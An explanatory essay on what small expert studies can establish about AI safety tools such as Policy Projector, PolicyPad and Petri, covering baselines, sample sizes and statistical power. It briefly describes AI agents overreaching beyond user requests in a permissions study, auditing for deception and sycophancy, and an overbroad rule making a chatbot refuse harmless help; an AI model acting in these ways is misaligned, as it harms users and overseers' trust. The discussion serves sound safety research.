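# How much small expert studies can show about AI safety tools

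## What is an expert study of a safety tool, and what is it supposed to show?

In an expert study of a safety tool, a small number of specialists, often about a dozen, use the tool or give judgements about it while researchers record what they do and say. A safety tool here means software or a procedure that helps people specify, inspect, audit or monitor an AI model's behaviour. Most such tools deal with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the studies come from human–computer interaction, the branch of computer science that studies how people work with software. AI companies also consult experts when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, so the value of small expert studies matters outside academic research too.

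### Three kinds of tool

Some tools help people write an LLM policy, which is a written set of rules for how a language model should behave. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as examples. Writing a policy is difficult because nobody can foresee everything users will ask. Policy Projector, a tool presented in *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025), lets the writer load a collection of a model's past answers, write an if-then rule, and see which answers the rule applies to. For example, the rule might be "If an answer contains medical advice and endorses a product, remove the endorsement and name a source."

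Other tools audit a model's behaviour by putting the model through many situations and looking for conduct its makers did not intend. One is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes in ordinary language a situation to test, such as an assistant finding evidence of fraud in a company's files. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the files and software, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. A separate AI model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. By May 2026, Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It then handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

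Some safety tools examine the computation behind a model's words. An LLM turns the words it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce new words. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in plain text, and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. It can still be wrong, so Anthropic's researchers try to confirm what they read by other methods. Older tools require more skill to use. The attribution graphs in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) show part of the chain of steps behind an answer, and it takes a trained researcher to interpret them.

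A person still does the last part of the work with all of these tools, by deciding what the rule should be, whether a transcript is alarming, or what a pattern of activations means. Testing the software alone therefore cannot show whether the tool is any good.

### Experts as users and experts as judges

Experts take part in this kind of research as users and as judges. Researchers watch the users work with the tool and treat what they do as evidence, including where they get stuck, which rules they write and which faults they find. Judges estimate whether a tool, safeguard or model meets some standard, and their estimates are the evidence.

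AI companies mostly ask experts for their judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. One company promises to seek outside experts' input on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards, and says it may ask again before its final decision. The company gets only half marks on replication because it does not commit to having outsiders reproduce or audit its results. Companies also ask their own employees, sometimes through a small staff survey.

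A single study can include both users and judges. In *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool for spotting privacy risks in AI products, 24 industry practitioners wrote privacy assessments and experts then rated their quality. Feng and colleagues had therapists and lawyers do both, first drafting policies and then rating those of another group in their field. A study can also mix the roles unintentionally. A participant who spends half an hour with a tool and then answers the question "Did it help you?" is acting as a judge of both the tool and their own performance.

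Studies also differ in whom they count as experts. Feng and colleagues, who acknowledge that expertise is contested, required at least two years of client-facing practice and an advanced degree, completed or in progress. Lam and colleagues looked for people who had worked first-hand on the safety of generative AI. A therapist may recognize that a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user is dangerous but not know how a model will interpret a written rule, and the reverse may be true of a policy designer at a technology company.

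### Four claims about a tool

A favourable study might support any of four claims:

1. Experts can use the tool.
2. Experts like the tool.
3. The tool changes what experts produce or find.
4. The tool makes the deployed model safer, "deployed" meaning the version in the hands of real users.

Each claim is stronger than the last, in that it bears more directly on safety and needs more evidence. But a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, auditors may hate a tedious checklist that still helps them find more faults.

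The distinction between using a tool and benefiting from it comes from Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*. They read 37 publications on tools for responsible AI, a neighbouring field concerned with matters such as fairness and transparency, and found that most evaluations dealt with usability, meaning how easily a given group can use the tool. Few dealt with effectiveness, the extent to which one can establish that using the tool causes a desired outcome in a given setting. Following the design researchers Greenberg and Buxton, Berman and colleagues point out that a tool can be usable but useless. They also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which means that a tool produces the desired outcome under ideal experimental conditions. A tool that works in a laboratory experiment may still be of little use to people in a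 busy office.

People who evaluate training courses have used a similar ladder for decades. According to EBSCO, Donald Kirkpatrick of the University of Wisconsin proposed in the 1950s that they look at reaction, learning, behaviour and results. The Open University describes "behaviour" as the step from classroom to workplace, and "results" as the effect on the organisation. The match with safety tools is loose, but the same worry applies, because trainees can enjoy a course and then work exactly as before.

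### How researchers gather the evidence

To find out whether experts can use a tool, researchers often hold a think-aloud session, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work on a task. Talking may change how they work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how 15 software professionals think about security when they code with AI, warns that thinking aloud may have made participants more deliberate than they are in routine work.

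Studies usually use Likert ratings to measure whether experts like the tool. Participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "The tool was helpful" on a fixed scale, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

To show that a tool changes the work, researchers have to compare it with a baseline, which is another tool or working method. For a policy-writing tool, the baseline could be current practice, which Lam and colleagues describe as mostly discussions, documents and hand-picked examples. It could also be a cut-down version of the same tool, as in the PolicyPad study. A comparison with current practice is closer to the choice an employer faces, while a comparison with a cut-down version is better for finding out which features matter.

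In a within-subjects design, the same people or groups work under every condition, with the tool and with the baseline, so a gifted participant raises both scores and doesn't bias the comparison. Practice and tiredness can still bias it, so researchers counterbalance the order by having half the participants start with the tool and half with the baseline. In a between-subjects design, each person works under only one condition. *Privy* used this design, with 12 people using a version built on an LLM and 12 using a version built on a template. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the average noticeably.

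The counterfactual is what would have happened without the tool. Researchers use a baseline condition to try to observe it in the laboratory. It is much harder to observe for a deployed model, because a company normally releases a model once, and that release already includes whatever the tool contributed.

Internal validity is how well a study's design supports the conclusion that the tool, and nothing else, caused the measured difference. External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, tasks and workplaces. Researchers often have to trade one for the other. Lam and colleagues prioritized external validity by studying working policy designers and using a list of harms that the participants already knew from their jobs. They accept that this design cannot yield reliable figures for differences in outcomes.

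### How evidence for one claim passes for evidence for the next

In an invented example, a bank runs a chatbot for its customers, and a tool called Lantern sorts the chatbot's conversations and shows the suspicious ones to an auditor. Ten auditors try Lantern for an hour. All ten load the conversations and flag at least one bad reply, so experts can use it. Nine then agree with the statement "Lantern helped me find problems", so experts think well of it. The project manager reports that Lantern helps auditors find more problems.

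Nobody has measured whether the tool helped the auditors find more problems. They might have found just as many by reading randomly chosen conversations for an hour, but the session did not include that comparison.

Suppose the bank now runs the comparison, and auditors find an average of six problems an hour with Lantern and four without. If the design was sound, this is good evidence that Lantern helps auditors find problems faster. The manager then tells the board that Lantern has made the chatbot safer, but the comparison doesn't show that. The two extra problems may be trivial, or the engineers may already have known about them from customer complaints. The engineers may never fix them, or may fix them with a rule so broad that the chatbot refuses to explain how to freeze a stolen card. To support the manager's claim, the bank would need to estimate how many harmful replies customers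 would have received without Lantern and compare that with the number they did receive.

The manager never lied. Much of the problem comes from the word "help", which fits all four claims equally well, so a board member can read the strongest claim where a researcher meant the weakest.

### Why so few experts take part

The samples are small mainly because few people write LLM policies, audit models or interpret activations for a living, and the work is new. Lam and colleagues recruited 12 people with first-hand experience of AI safety policy at a large technology company, and ten of them had worked on policy for generative AI for less than a year.

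Most of these specialists also work for a handful of employers. Lam and colleagues explain that few companies deploy LLMs and that those companies generally keep outsiders away from safety work. They therefore recruited inside Apple, where they had built the tool. Their participants were real practitioners, but all of them worked for the same company as the tool's makers.

Confidentiality also limits how much even official outside evaluators can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many have only "black-box" access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot examine its activations. They also often get days when they would need weeks. For example, two outside groups, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies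 restrict access because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think technical safeguards, contracts and controlled access could probably contain these risks.

Confidentiality most restricts studies of tools for inspecting a model's internals, because these tools don't work with black-box access. Outsiders can practise on open models, whose internals anyone can download, and Anthropic has released versions of its tools for several of them. The people who can try these tools on a company's closed models are mostly its own staff.

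Money is a smaller obstacle. Feng and colleagues paid each participant $150 for a 90-minute study, and so did *Privy*. At that rate, a hundred participants would cost $15,000 in fees, though someone would also have to run the sessions and go through the transcripts.

A shortage of experts does not explain every small sample. There are plenty of therapists and lawyers, but Feng and colleagues worked with only 22, recruited through personal connections, mailing lists and professional channels. They wanted to watch groups of two to four people argue over the wording of a policy, and such studies tend to be small however many volunteers there are.

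## What did the studies of policy-writing tools do and find?

The people who built the policy-writing tools Policy Projector and PolicyPad also ran the expert studies of them. Lam and colleagues had 12 Apple employees try Policy Projector without a baseline, while Feng and colleagues compared PolicyPad with a simpler tool. The studies offer some evidence that experts can use these tools and like them, and that the tools change what experts write. Neither study measured the safety of a deployed model.

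### An hour with Policy Projector

Policy Projector displays a model's past answers as dots on a map, with similar answers near each other. Users sort the answers into "concepts", each with a name and a definition, and an LLM matches answers to the definitions. The if-then rules refer to these concepts. When an answer matches a rule, the tool can block it, show a warning before it, or steer the model to add or suppress certain kinds of content. A "Suggest" button proposes concepts missing from the current list.

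The 12 participants had worked on generative AI safety policy for an average of 0.9 years, though all had longer experience in a related area. Most were designing the safety policy for a particular Apple feature. In the study, the participants wrote a policy for an imaginary feature that summarizes a user's emails and text messages. Lam and colleagues loaded the tool with 400 messages by red-teamers, people who try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. They added a summary of each message, generated by Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

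Each session was a 60-minute video call. After a short tutorial, all participants started with a written taxonomy of harms, which listed categories with definitions and examples. They spent five minutes reading it and looking for gaps, then five minutes looking for more gaps with the tool. They spent another five minutes writing a policy to fill one of the gaps. Then they had 20 minutes to write whatever policies they liked, and ten for a survey and an interview.

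When working from the taxonomy, four of the 12 participants thought it was comprehensive and found no gaps. With the tool, all 12 found gaps, including some they had not mentioned before. This is the study's best evidence for the third claim, that a tool changes what experts produce or find, but it is weak because everyone used the tool on their second search, and nobody did a second search without it.

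The 12 participants wrote 24 policies. They drew on 12 concepts from the taxonomy and defined 31 of their own. Only three of those 31 overlapped with another participant's, and every participant defined at least one concept that nobody else did, so an additional participant would probably have added more.

Some of the policies deal with cases that a cruder rule would get wrong. One participant noticed that if the feature refuses to summarize violent messages, a user might never learn that someone is threatening them. They wrote a rule called "Do not block threats", which shows a warning and lets the summary through. But the study's version of the tool could join concepts only with AND, so the rule applied only to messages that contained violent content, graphic violence, interpersonal violence and a threat together. It would have missed a politely worded threat. The participant had wanted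 OR, which Lam and colleagues added after the study.

Nobody outside the sessions judged whether the policies were good. One participant wrote a rule to block cyber-bullying and defined it as "Content that affects the user's mental health and state", which would also cover a kind message from a friend. The abstract gives incorrect gender assumptions as an example of a problem the tool helped people write policies about. One participant defined a concept called "Misgendering", but none of the 24 rules listed in the appendix uses it. The number of policies therefore supports the first claim, that experts can use the tool, but is little evidence of whether they wrote better policies than they would have without it.

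The survey results address the second claim, that experts like the tool. Eleven of the 12 found it helpful for writing policies, and ten found it expressive, meaning it let them say what they wanted. All 12 rated finding gaps as easier with the tool than in their normal work, though some still found it hard. The study did not include their normal work as a condition, so they were comparing an hour with the tool to their memory of their jobs.

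In the interviews, several participants said the map gave them an overview they couldn't get from the slides and documents they normally work with. One said it showed more than the "cherry-picked examples that people will present in policy meetings". Others liked being able to create a category on the spot, instead of relying on keyword matching or paying for new data labels as they normally would. Unlike scores on a seven-point scale, these comments explain why participants rated the tool highly and suggest where it might be useful.

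Participants also differed in how much they tested their work. Those most interested in concepts tended to check which messages matched a concept and correct its definition. Those most interested in the if-then rules spent less time testing. They had decided what outcome they wanted and mainly looked for a way to express it. Less testing is a risk if a rule has to work on messages nobody has read yet, and a survey question about satisfaction would not detect that risk.

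Lam and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They concede that participants may have rated the tool favorably because they were excited to get any tool, and that people from one company may share a perspective. Three participants were at first confused about how concepts differ from policies. No one had tried the tool in a team's everyday work or on the millions of cases a real product would generate. Lam and colleagues say researchers would need controlled tasks in counterbalanced order to measure the tool's effect.

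### Does Policy Projector's software work?

Lam and colleagues also tested the software separately. These tests matter for all four claims, because a map that puts answers in the wrong categories could mislead even an expert, but they don't establish any of the claims.

The researchers first tested the "Suggest" button. They took 338 red-teaming conversations already labeled with 18 categories of harm, hid eight of the categories, and had the tool propose what was missing. They did this for five random sets of eight. On average, a single run recovered 40.0% of the hidden categories, or about three of the eight, and three runs together recovered 72.5%, or about six. The tool repeatedly missed "Adult content" and "Conspiracy theories & misinformation". The researchers think this may be because their instructions to the LLM asked for harms, and these categories are less obviously harmful than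 violence. Some suggestions that matched no hidden category, such as "Harmful medical advice", might still have been useful.

Next, the researchers checked whether the tool puts cases under the right concept. They picked ten concepts that participants had written, and one researcher labelled 30 cases for each by hand. The tool agreed with that researcher on 85.8% of cases. Its recall was 99.2%, meaning it caught nearly all the cases that belonged to a concept. Its precision was 67.2%, meaning about a third of the cases it put under a concept did not belong there.

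Lam and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision, because a person will check the matches and discard the wrong ones. That is reasonable while someone is drafting a policy, but if the same classifier blocked summaries automatically, about one in three blocks would be a mistake.

The recall figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the researcher checked few of the cases the tool didn't match. For a typical concept, the tool matched about 12 of the 400 cases. The researcher labelled most or all of those, but only about 18 of the other 388 or so. One missed case among those 18 could represent about 20 in the full collection.

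The last test covered steering, the feature that makes a model leave something out of its answer. Participants had written five rules to suppress a concept, such as name-calling or graphic violence. For each rule, a researcher wrote up to five sample summaries without the unwanted content, and the tool trained a small adjustment to Llama 3 8B on them. A separate LLM then judged new summaries. The unwanted concept appeared in 72% of the original model's outputs and in 31% after training on five samples.

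This is the only result in the paper that measures a change in a model's behaviour, so it comes closest to the fourth claim, but it still falls well short of it. The researchers tested a small research model on about five messages per concept, and the score measured only whether the unwanted content was gone. A summary that left out everything important would have scored perfectly. With one training sample, the model that was supposed to stop name-calling summarized an insulting message as "You guys are losers." With five, it reported that someone was being mean to a group of people. Lam and colleagues say that steering is not ready for use in products.

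### What OpenAI's expert workshops lacked

Before building PolicyPad, Feng and colleagues spent 15 weeks watching experts write policies without such a tool. From January to April 2024, OpenAI and a few outside researchers, including members of Feng's team, held 19 online workshops with nine clinical mental health experts to write rules for how a model should answer users who ask about their mental health. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the experts sorted example questions into categories, then drafted, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

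The experts' biggest problem was that they had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't see what a rule would do. One said that a rule that sounds good may have "an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts had internet access throughout and could have experimented with a public chatbot, but Feng and colleagues never saw anyone do so.

The experts also spent a lot of time on wording. They made better progress when they had example conversations to work from. For instance, after reading one, an expert said the model should ask how severe a user's dark thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another expert proposed having users rate how safe they felt from zero to ten. All of the experts enjoyed working together live and found it productive.

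These observations come from real policy work at an AI company, which is rare in this literature, and they are good evidence of what the experts needed. They do not show whether the rules improved ChatGPT, because Feng and colleagues do not report what OpenAI did with the rules.

In the last three workshops, the researchers showed the experts early versions of PolicyPad and revised it in response to their comments. The finished tool is a shared document with a chatbot beside it, and the chatbot follows whatever policy the document contains. Users can open example conversations, regenerate the chatbot's reply after changing a rule, or continue a conversation to see whether the rule still works. They can also rewrite a bad reply together, and the tool then suggests a policy statement that would produce a reply closer to theirs. A short checklist reminds the group of the qualities of a good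 policy, such as drawing on professional practice.

### PolicyPad against a simpler tool

For the evaluation, Feng and colleagues recruited 10 mental health experts, who averaged 10.5 years of practice, and 12 legal experts, who averaged 5.6. Five of the mental health experts had already taken part in the OpenAI workshops. The 22 experts worked in eight groups.

Every group used both PolicyPad and the baseline, in counterbalanced order. With one tool they wrote rules for the chatbot's conversational tone, and with the other they wrote guardrails, or hard limits on what it may do. The researchers also varied which task went with which tool. Groups had 25 minutes to write with each tool. Before writing, they got a 15-minute demonstration of PolicyPad and a 5-minute one of the baseline, which had fewer features to explain. The paper's first author facilitated every session.

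The baseline had the same shared document and policy-following chatbot, but lacked the built-in example conversations, the checklist and the suggested policy statements. Groups could ask for a separate document containing the opening messages of the examples. This baseline was harder to beat than current practice would have been, because the experts at OpenAI had mostly lacked a way to try their rules on a model, and the baseline provided one. The study can therefore show what the other features add to that ability, but not how much the ability itself helps.

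The main outcome was novelty, which Feng and colleagues defined by comparison with three existing sets of rules: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and a set of principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. They scored each policy statement in three steps:

1. An LLM, GPT-4.1, judged whether the statement was novel, using three prompts with different definitions of novelty. A statement that failed any of the three counted as not novel.
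2. For the remaining statements, GPT-4.1 pulled out the most relevant passages from the existing rules, and the first author checked them for errors and omissions.
3. Two members of the research team judged each remaining statement independently and then discussed their disagreements, of which there were a fair number. They could not agree on two statements and counted both as not novel.

By this measure, 40 of the statements written with PolicyPad were novel (51.9%), compared with 10 of those written with the baseline (18.2%). These percentages imply totals of about 77 and 55, so the groups wrote more statements overall with PolicyPad, but slightly fewer familiar ones (about 37, compared with about 45).

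This is much better evidence for the third claim than anything in the Policy Projector study, because the same groups worked under both conditions and had the same amount of time to write in each. The gap is large, but all the statements came from eight groups, and Feng and colleagues report no significance test for it.

Some of the novelty may have come from the software. Whenever PolicyPad suggested a policy statement after a participant rewrote a reply, the participant accepted it. One participant said the suggestions were worth accepting even when they weren't quite right, because they led to other ideas. Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 77 statements began as suggestions.

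Many of the novel statements are more specific than general rulebooks. One legal group wrote that the model should answer questions about what a user can do but refer the user to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Another wanted the model to find out which jurisdiction the user is in before giving a full answer. A mental health group wrote that the model should explain early that the conversation is not confidential, then ask whether the user has questions about that.

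But a novel rule can be bad, and a company may have had good reason to leave an idea out of its published policy. The study's best check on this is how the groups rated one another's policies. They scored policies from 1 to 5 on how far they covered important considerations and how much the raters agreed with them. The typical rating was 4 on both questions for both tools, with no significant difference between the tools (p = 0.65 for importance and p = 0.74 for agreement). So the experts rated the more novel policies about as highly as the others. That weakens the case that PolicyPad led to better policies, though with so few ratings the study could easily have missed a real difference.

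Feng and colleagues also asked whether each policy met the checklist's criteria, such as being clear and drawing on professional practice. They dropped this question from the analysis because some experts disagreed with the checklist itself. Several lawyers, for example, objected that the rules of their profession don't apply to an AI system.

PolicyPad did well on the first two claims. All eight groups produced policies with it, and participants particularly praised the shared example conversations. Some groups in the baseline condition tried to recreate that feature by sharing a screen or pasting replies into the document. These attempts are more convincing than praise because they took some effort.

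Participants also said they could see the chatbot improve as they edited. At the end of one session, a legal expert reported that everything the group had discussed now showed up in the replies. But this happened with both tools, and the people judging the replies had written the rules themselves.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. All but two participants were based in the United States, so the policies reflect American law and mental health care. Each task started from only five example conversations, and a different five might have led to different rules. The researchers wrote the users' follow-up messages, and real users may write differently. A facilitator can influence a group, and the researchers suggest trying other facilitation styles. The policies were rough drafts, and the researchers left the work of turning them into something a company could train a model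 on for later.

### Adoption, and a study that measured protection

Both tools are open source, but there is little public evidence that anyone uses either in their regular work. Apple's web page about Lam and colleagues' paper repeats the abstract and mentions no team that has adopted the tool.

Other researchers have taken up the ideas. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) presents a tool for refining a model's instructions by labelling examples, and its participants said that seeing varied examples helped them set more detailed standards. According to the paper, Policy Maps "showed" that looking at concrete cases helps designers define their own categories. In the Policy Maps study, Lam and colleagues observed people defining categories while looking at cases, and those people said the cases helped, but the researchers did not compare them with people who had no cases.

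IBM has gone further in using written policies in its own work. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) describe a format in which a lawyer can list what a model's reply may and may not contain. Software can then generate training and test data from the list. They had legal and technical users try the format. They also report that IBM Research needed the format's version numbers when outside auditors certified how it develops its Granite models. This is evidence that people used the format at work, but it is a different tool from the others, and passing an audit of procedures does not show that the models behave better.

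A larger experiment on rules for AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending email or spending money) provides an example of what the two main studies left out. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, assigned 113 people without a software background to one of three ways of supervising an agent. One group approved or refused each action, and another left the decision to a model. The third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. All three groups supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

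The people who wrote rules blocked the least of the agent's overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day, and they approved many actions they should have refused. Of the 148 overreaching actions that got through, a person had approved 133.

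The rules reduced interruptions from an average of 18.0 prompts to 10.9. This would have looked like a success if the experiment had measured only convenience, but it also recorded which actions went through, so Yan could see the problem.

The participants were members of the public setting simple permissions in a simulation, so we can't tell from the result whether policies written by therapists or Apple's designers would work. But Feng and colleagues could have run a similar test, because they had 16 drafts, eight from each tool, and a chatbot that could follow any of them. They could have tested the chatbot on a new set of conversations under each draft and asked experts to rate the replies without telling them which tool had produced the draft.

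## What can a study of a dozen experts establish?

Twelve people tried Policy Projector and 22 tried PolicyPad. Samples of that size are normal in human–computer interaction. Caine counted the participants in studies presented in 2014 at CHI, the field's main conference (*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, 2016). The most common sample size was 12. Half of the studies had fewer than 18 participants, and 70% had fewer than 30.

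A study of a dozen experts can reveal a problem with a tool, and it can show that most similar experts would approve of the tool. It can detect a large improvement in people's work, but it usually can't measure the size of that improvement. Experts' approval doesn't show that they are right about the tool, however many of them approve.

### Why the field accepts small samples

Many CHI papers present the first study of a new technology. The researchers may have only a few prototypes or need people who are hard to recruit, such as surgeons. The first few participants tend to reveal the most obvious problems, and after a certain point each further participant adds less. Caine therefore rejects a threshold below which any sample is "too small", and argues that a reviewer should say what the sample is too small for.

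Researchers can decide how many participants to recruit based on what their resources allow, an expert's advice, or the sample sizes in earlier papers. Expert recommendations for usability tests range from about four people to about ten. Caine warns against relying on earlier papers alone, because a common sample size may be wrong for the question being studied.

The most defensible way to choose a sample size for a statistical comparison is a power analysis. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers had used a power analysis.

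Researchers who run interviews often stop at saturation, the point at which new participants add no new information. Caine notes that nobody can predict when a study will reach saturation, and that it is hard to prove that one has. The Policy Projector study was far from saturation. A standard estimate of the chance that the next concept will be new is the share of concepts that have come up only once. In that study, the share was 28 of 31, or about 90%.

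### What five users can find, and what twelve can miss

The best-known argument for small samples concerns finding problems. Suppose a problem affects a share p of users, and whether one user meets it has no bearing on whether another does. The chance that one user misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n users miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore:

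1 − (1 − p)^n

According to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found in 1993 that a single user had, on average, a 31% chance of encountering a given usability problem across the projects they studied. At that rate, there is an 84% chance that at least one of five users will encounter the problem. This led to a popular guideline to test with five users, fix the problems they find, and test again.

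The formula gives much less comfort when problems are rare:

| Share of users the problem affects | Chance that 5 users meet it | Chance that 12 users meet it | Chance that 60 users meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 45% |

Lantern is an invented tool that shows a bank's auditors suspicious conversations from the bank's chatbot. If one auditor in 20 misreads a colour on the screen and skips the most dangerous conversations, a study of 12 auditors has only a 46% chance of including anyone who makes the mistake.

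Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested the guideline. Sixty people used a time-sheet program, and Faulkner drew random sets of them to see how many of the known problems each set had found. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. Sets of five averaged 86%, according to the table from Faulkner's paper that appears in UXmatters' *How to Determine the Right Number of Participants for Usability Studies* (2016). So the guideline holds on average, but a researcher who runs one study with five people can't know whether they found nearly all the problems or only about half.

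Even these figures are a little too high, because Faulkner had to treat the problems that 60 people found as the complete list. A group of 60 would, more often than not, miss a problem that affects 1% of users.

An average value of p can also be misleading. Suppose half of a tool's problems affect 57% of users each and the other half affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find only about 61% of the problems, because they would find nearly all the common ones and miss most of the rare ones. If a problem can't come up during the session, p is zero and no number of participants will find it. For example, participants who work with 400 messages for an hour won't discover problems that appear only with ten million.

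UXmatters advises using more participants when an undiscovered problem could do serious harm, and accepts fewer when another round of testing will follow. The harm a flawed safety tool could do is a reason to use a larger sample. A small sample is easier to defend if the makers plan to test the tool again before anyone relies on it.

### The dispute over usability tests

Some researchers object to the tests themselves, whatever the sample size. Greenberg and Buxton (2008), in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, complain that CHI researchers often choose a method because reviewers like it, and then look for a question that fits. They also think that many comparisons of a new tool with an old one are "existence proofs", in which the researcher, often without realizing it, sets up a situation that favours the new tool and shows that it does better there. It would be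 surprising if an inventor couldn't find one such situation. A more scientific test would try to prove the tool's makers wrong, and other teams would repeat it. But Greenberg and Buxton report that reviewers tend to reject replications because someone "has done it before". Caine adds that replication matters most when the original samples were small.

Greenberg and Buxton are just as worried that good ideas will fail bad tests. In 1901 Guglielmo Marconi sent three barely audible clicks across the Atlantic, using balloons to lift the antenna. This was unimpressive as a usability test, and Marconi reportedly expected ships to use radio but did not foresee broadcasting. Testing an invention this early mostly measures how unfinished it is. Greenberg and Buxton would let inventors support a new design in other ways, such as explaining their choices, presenting case studies, or submitting the design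 to experienced critics.

This defence of unfinished inventions is weaker for a safety tool. Radio could take decades to show its value, but a company that releases a model because an auditing tool found nothing alarming is relying on the tool to work now.

Dan Olsen, a computer scientist, warned in 2007 of a "usability trap". Usability tests assume that people can use a system with little training, that a standard task exists for comparing it with other systems, and that the task fits into one session. Systems research rarely meets these conditions, and neither does writing LLM policies. It has no standard task, and a real policy takes far longer to write than the 20 to 25 minutes that participants had in the two studies.

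Others defended the tests. Greenberg and Buxton cite Shumin Zhai, who had argued that evaluation, for all its faults, is better than nothing, and they agree that this is true in many cases. In the discussion after their talk, according to one attendee's account in Ghostweather's *CHI 2008 Conf* (2008), people pointed out that the pressure to publish makes it hard to follow a risky invention for years, especially for graduate students. The attendee also doubted that a mostly academic audience could judge good design without a user study. I think that doubt applies to safety tools as well.

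 If nobody tests a tool, a company has to choose it on its makers' reputation or on how convincing the demonstration was.

Ledo, Houben and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research*, looked at what researchers do in practice. They read 68 papers on toolkits, software with which people build interactive systems of their own, and found four strategies:

- **Demonstration** (66 papers). The makers show examples of what people could build. This proves that the examples are possible, but not that anyone except the makers could produce them.
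- **Usage** (35 papers). Other people try the toolkit, sometimes alongside a baseline. A session covers only a small part of what a toolkit can do, and the chosen tasks may favour it.
- **Technical performance** (18 papers). The makers measure speed or accuracy, which says little about what the toolkit is like to use.
- **Heuristics**. Someone checks the toolkit against a list of design principles, without any participants. Every paper that did this also used another strategy.

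Ledo and colleagues think researchers should choose an evaluation strategy that fits their claims. By that standard, Lam and colleagues did well to test Policy Projector's software separately from their sessions with experts. But none of the four strategies, as toolkit researchers normally use them, would show that a deployed model had become safer.

The argument has continued. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* appeared in 2026, and

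 the paper makes the case that usability tests and short laboratory studies are often insufficient for adaptive, open-ended systems. In *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (2022), which answers critics of software for exploring complex data, one interviewee remarks that few such systems get a long-term study in the field. Several papers in that area also claimed to contain a case study when they had only described how someone might use the system.

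Hartmann (2026), in *The Systems Paper is Dead. Long Live the Systems Paper*, argues that AI coding agents have changed what a study should achieve. When a prototype took months to build, it was reasonable to build one and confirm that it worked. Students can now build one in days, and confirming that one design works rarely reveals much about others. Hartmann would like researchers to compare whole families of prototypes, or to put them into real use and see what surprises them. Faster prototyping would also make it easier to give every safety tool a proper baseline. But Hartmann expects evaluation to become the bottleneck wherever people can't automate it, and experts who can evaluate safety tools are already scarce.

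### Eleven out of twelve

Eleven of the 12 experts who tried Policy Projector found it helpful for writing policies. If they were a random sample, we could use their answers to estimate what share of all such experts would agree.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in at least 95% of samples. If 11 of 12 experts find a tool helpful, the exact interval runs from about 62% to 99.8%. That is good evidence that most experts would find the tool helpful, but it doesn't establish whether nearly all of them would or fewer than two-thirds.

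A result of zero also leaves considerable uncertainty. If none of the 12 experts says that a tool misled them, the true share who would say so could still be as high as about 22%, using a one-sided 95% bound. This applies the problem-discovery formula in reverse, because if 22% of experts would say so, a sample of 12 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. One AI lab based part of a safety judgement on a survey of 16 staff, and for a sample of that size the bound is still 17%. To lower the bound to 5%, researchers would need 59 people, all giving the same answer.

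The interval is slightly narrower when the profession is tiny. If only 40 people in the world did this work and researchers drew 12 of them at random, the lower end of the interval for 11 out of 12 would rise from 62% to about 68%. But Lam and colleagues recruited all their participants at one company, and no formula can correct for the difference between those people and everyone else in the profession.

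### Comparing two tools

A study needs more people to measure an improvement than to establish that most participants approve of a tool. With Lantern, auditors found an average of two more problems an hour. Whether a study of 12 auditors could reliably detect that gain depends on how much the gain varies from one auditor to another. Statisticians express the gain relative to this variation by dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of the individual gains, which measures their spread.

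If the standard deviation is two problems, the effect is 1.0, and a study in which 12 auditors work both with and without Lantern has about an 88% chance of detecting it. If the standard deviation is four problems, the effect is 0.5 and the chance falls to about 35%. To reach the conventional 80% power with 12 people, the effect must be about 0.9, which is large. Detecting an effect of 0.5 with the same power requires 34 people.

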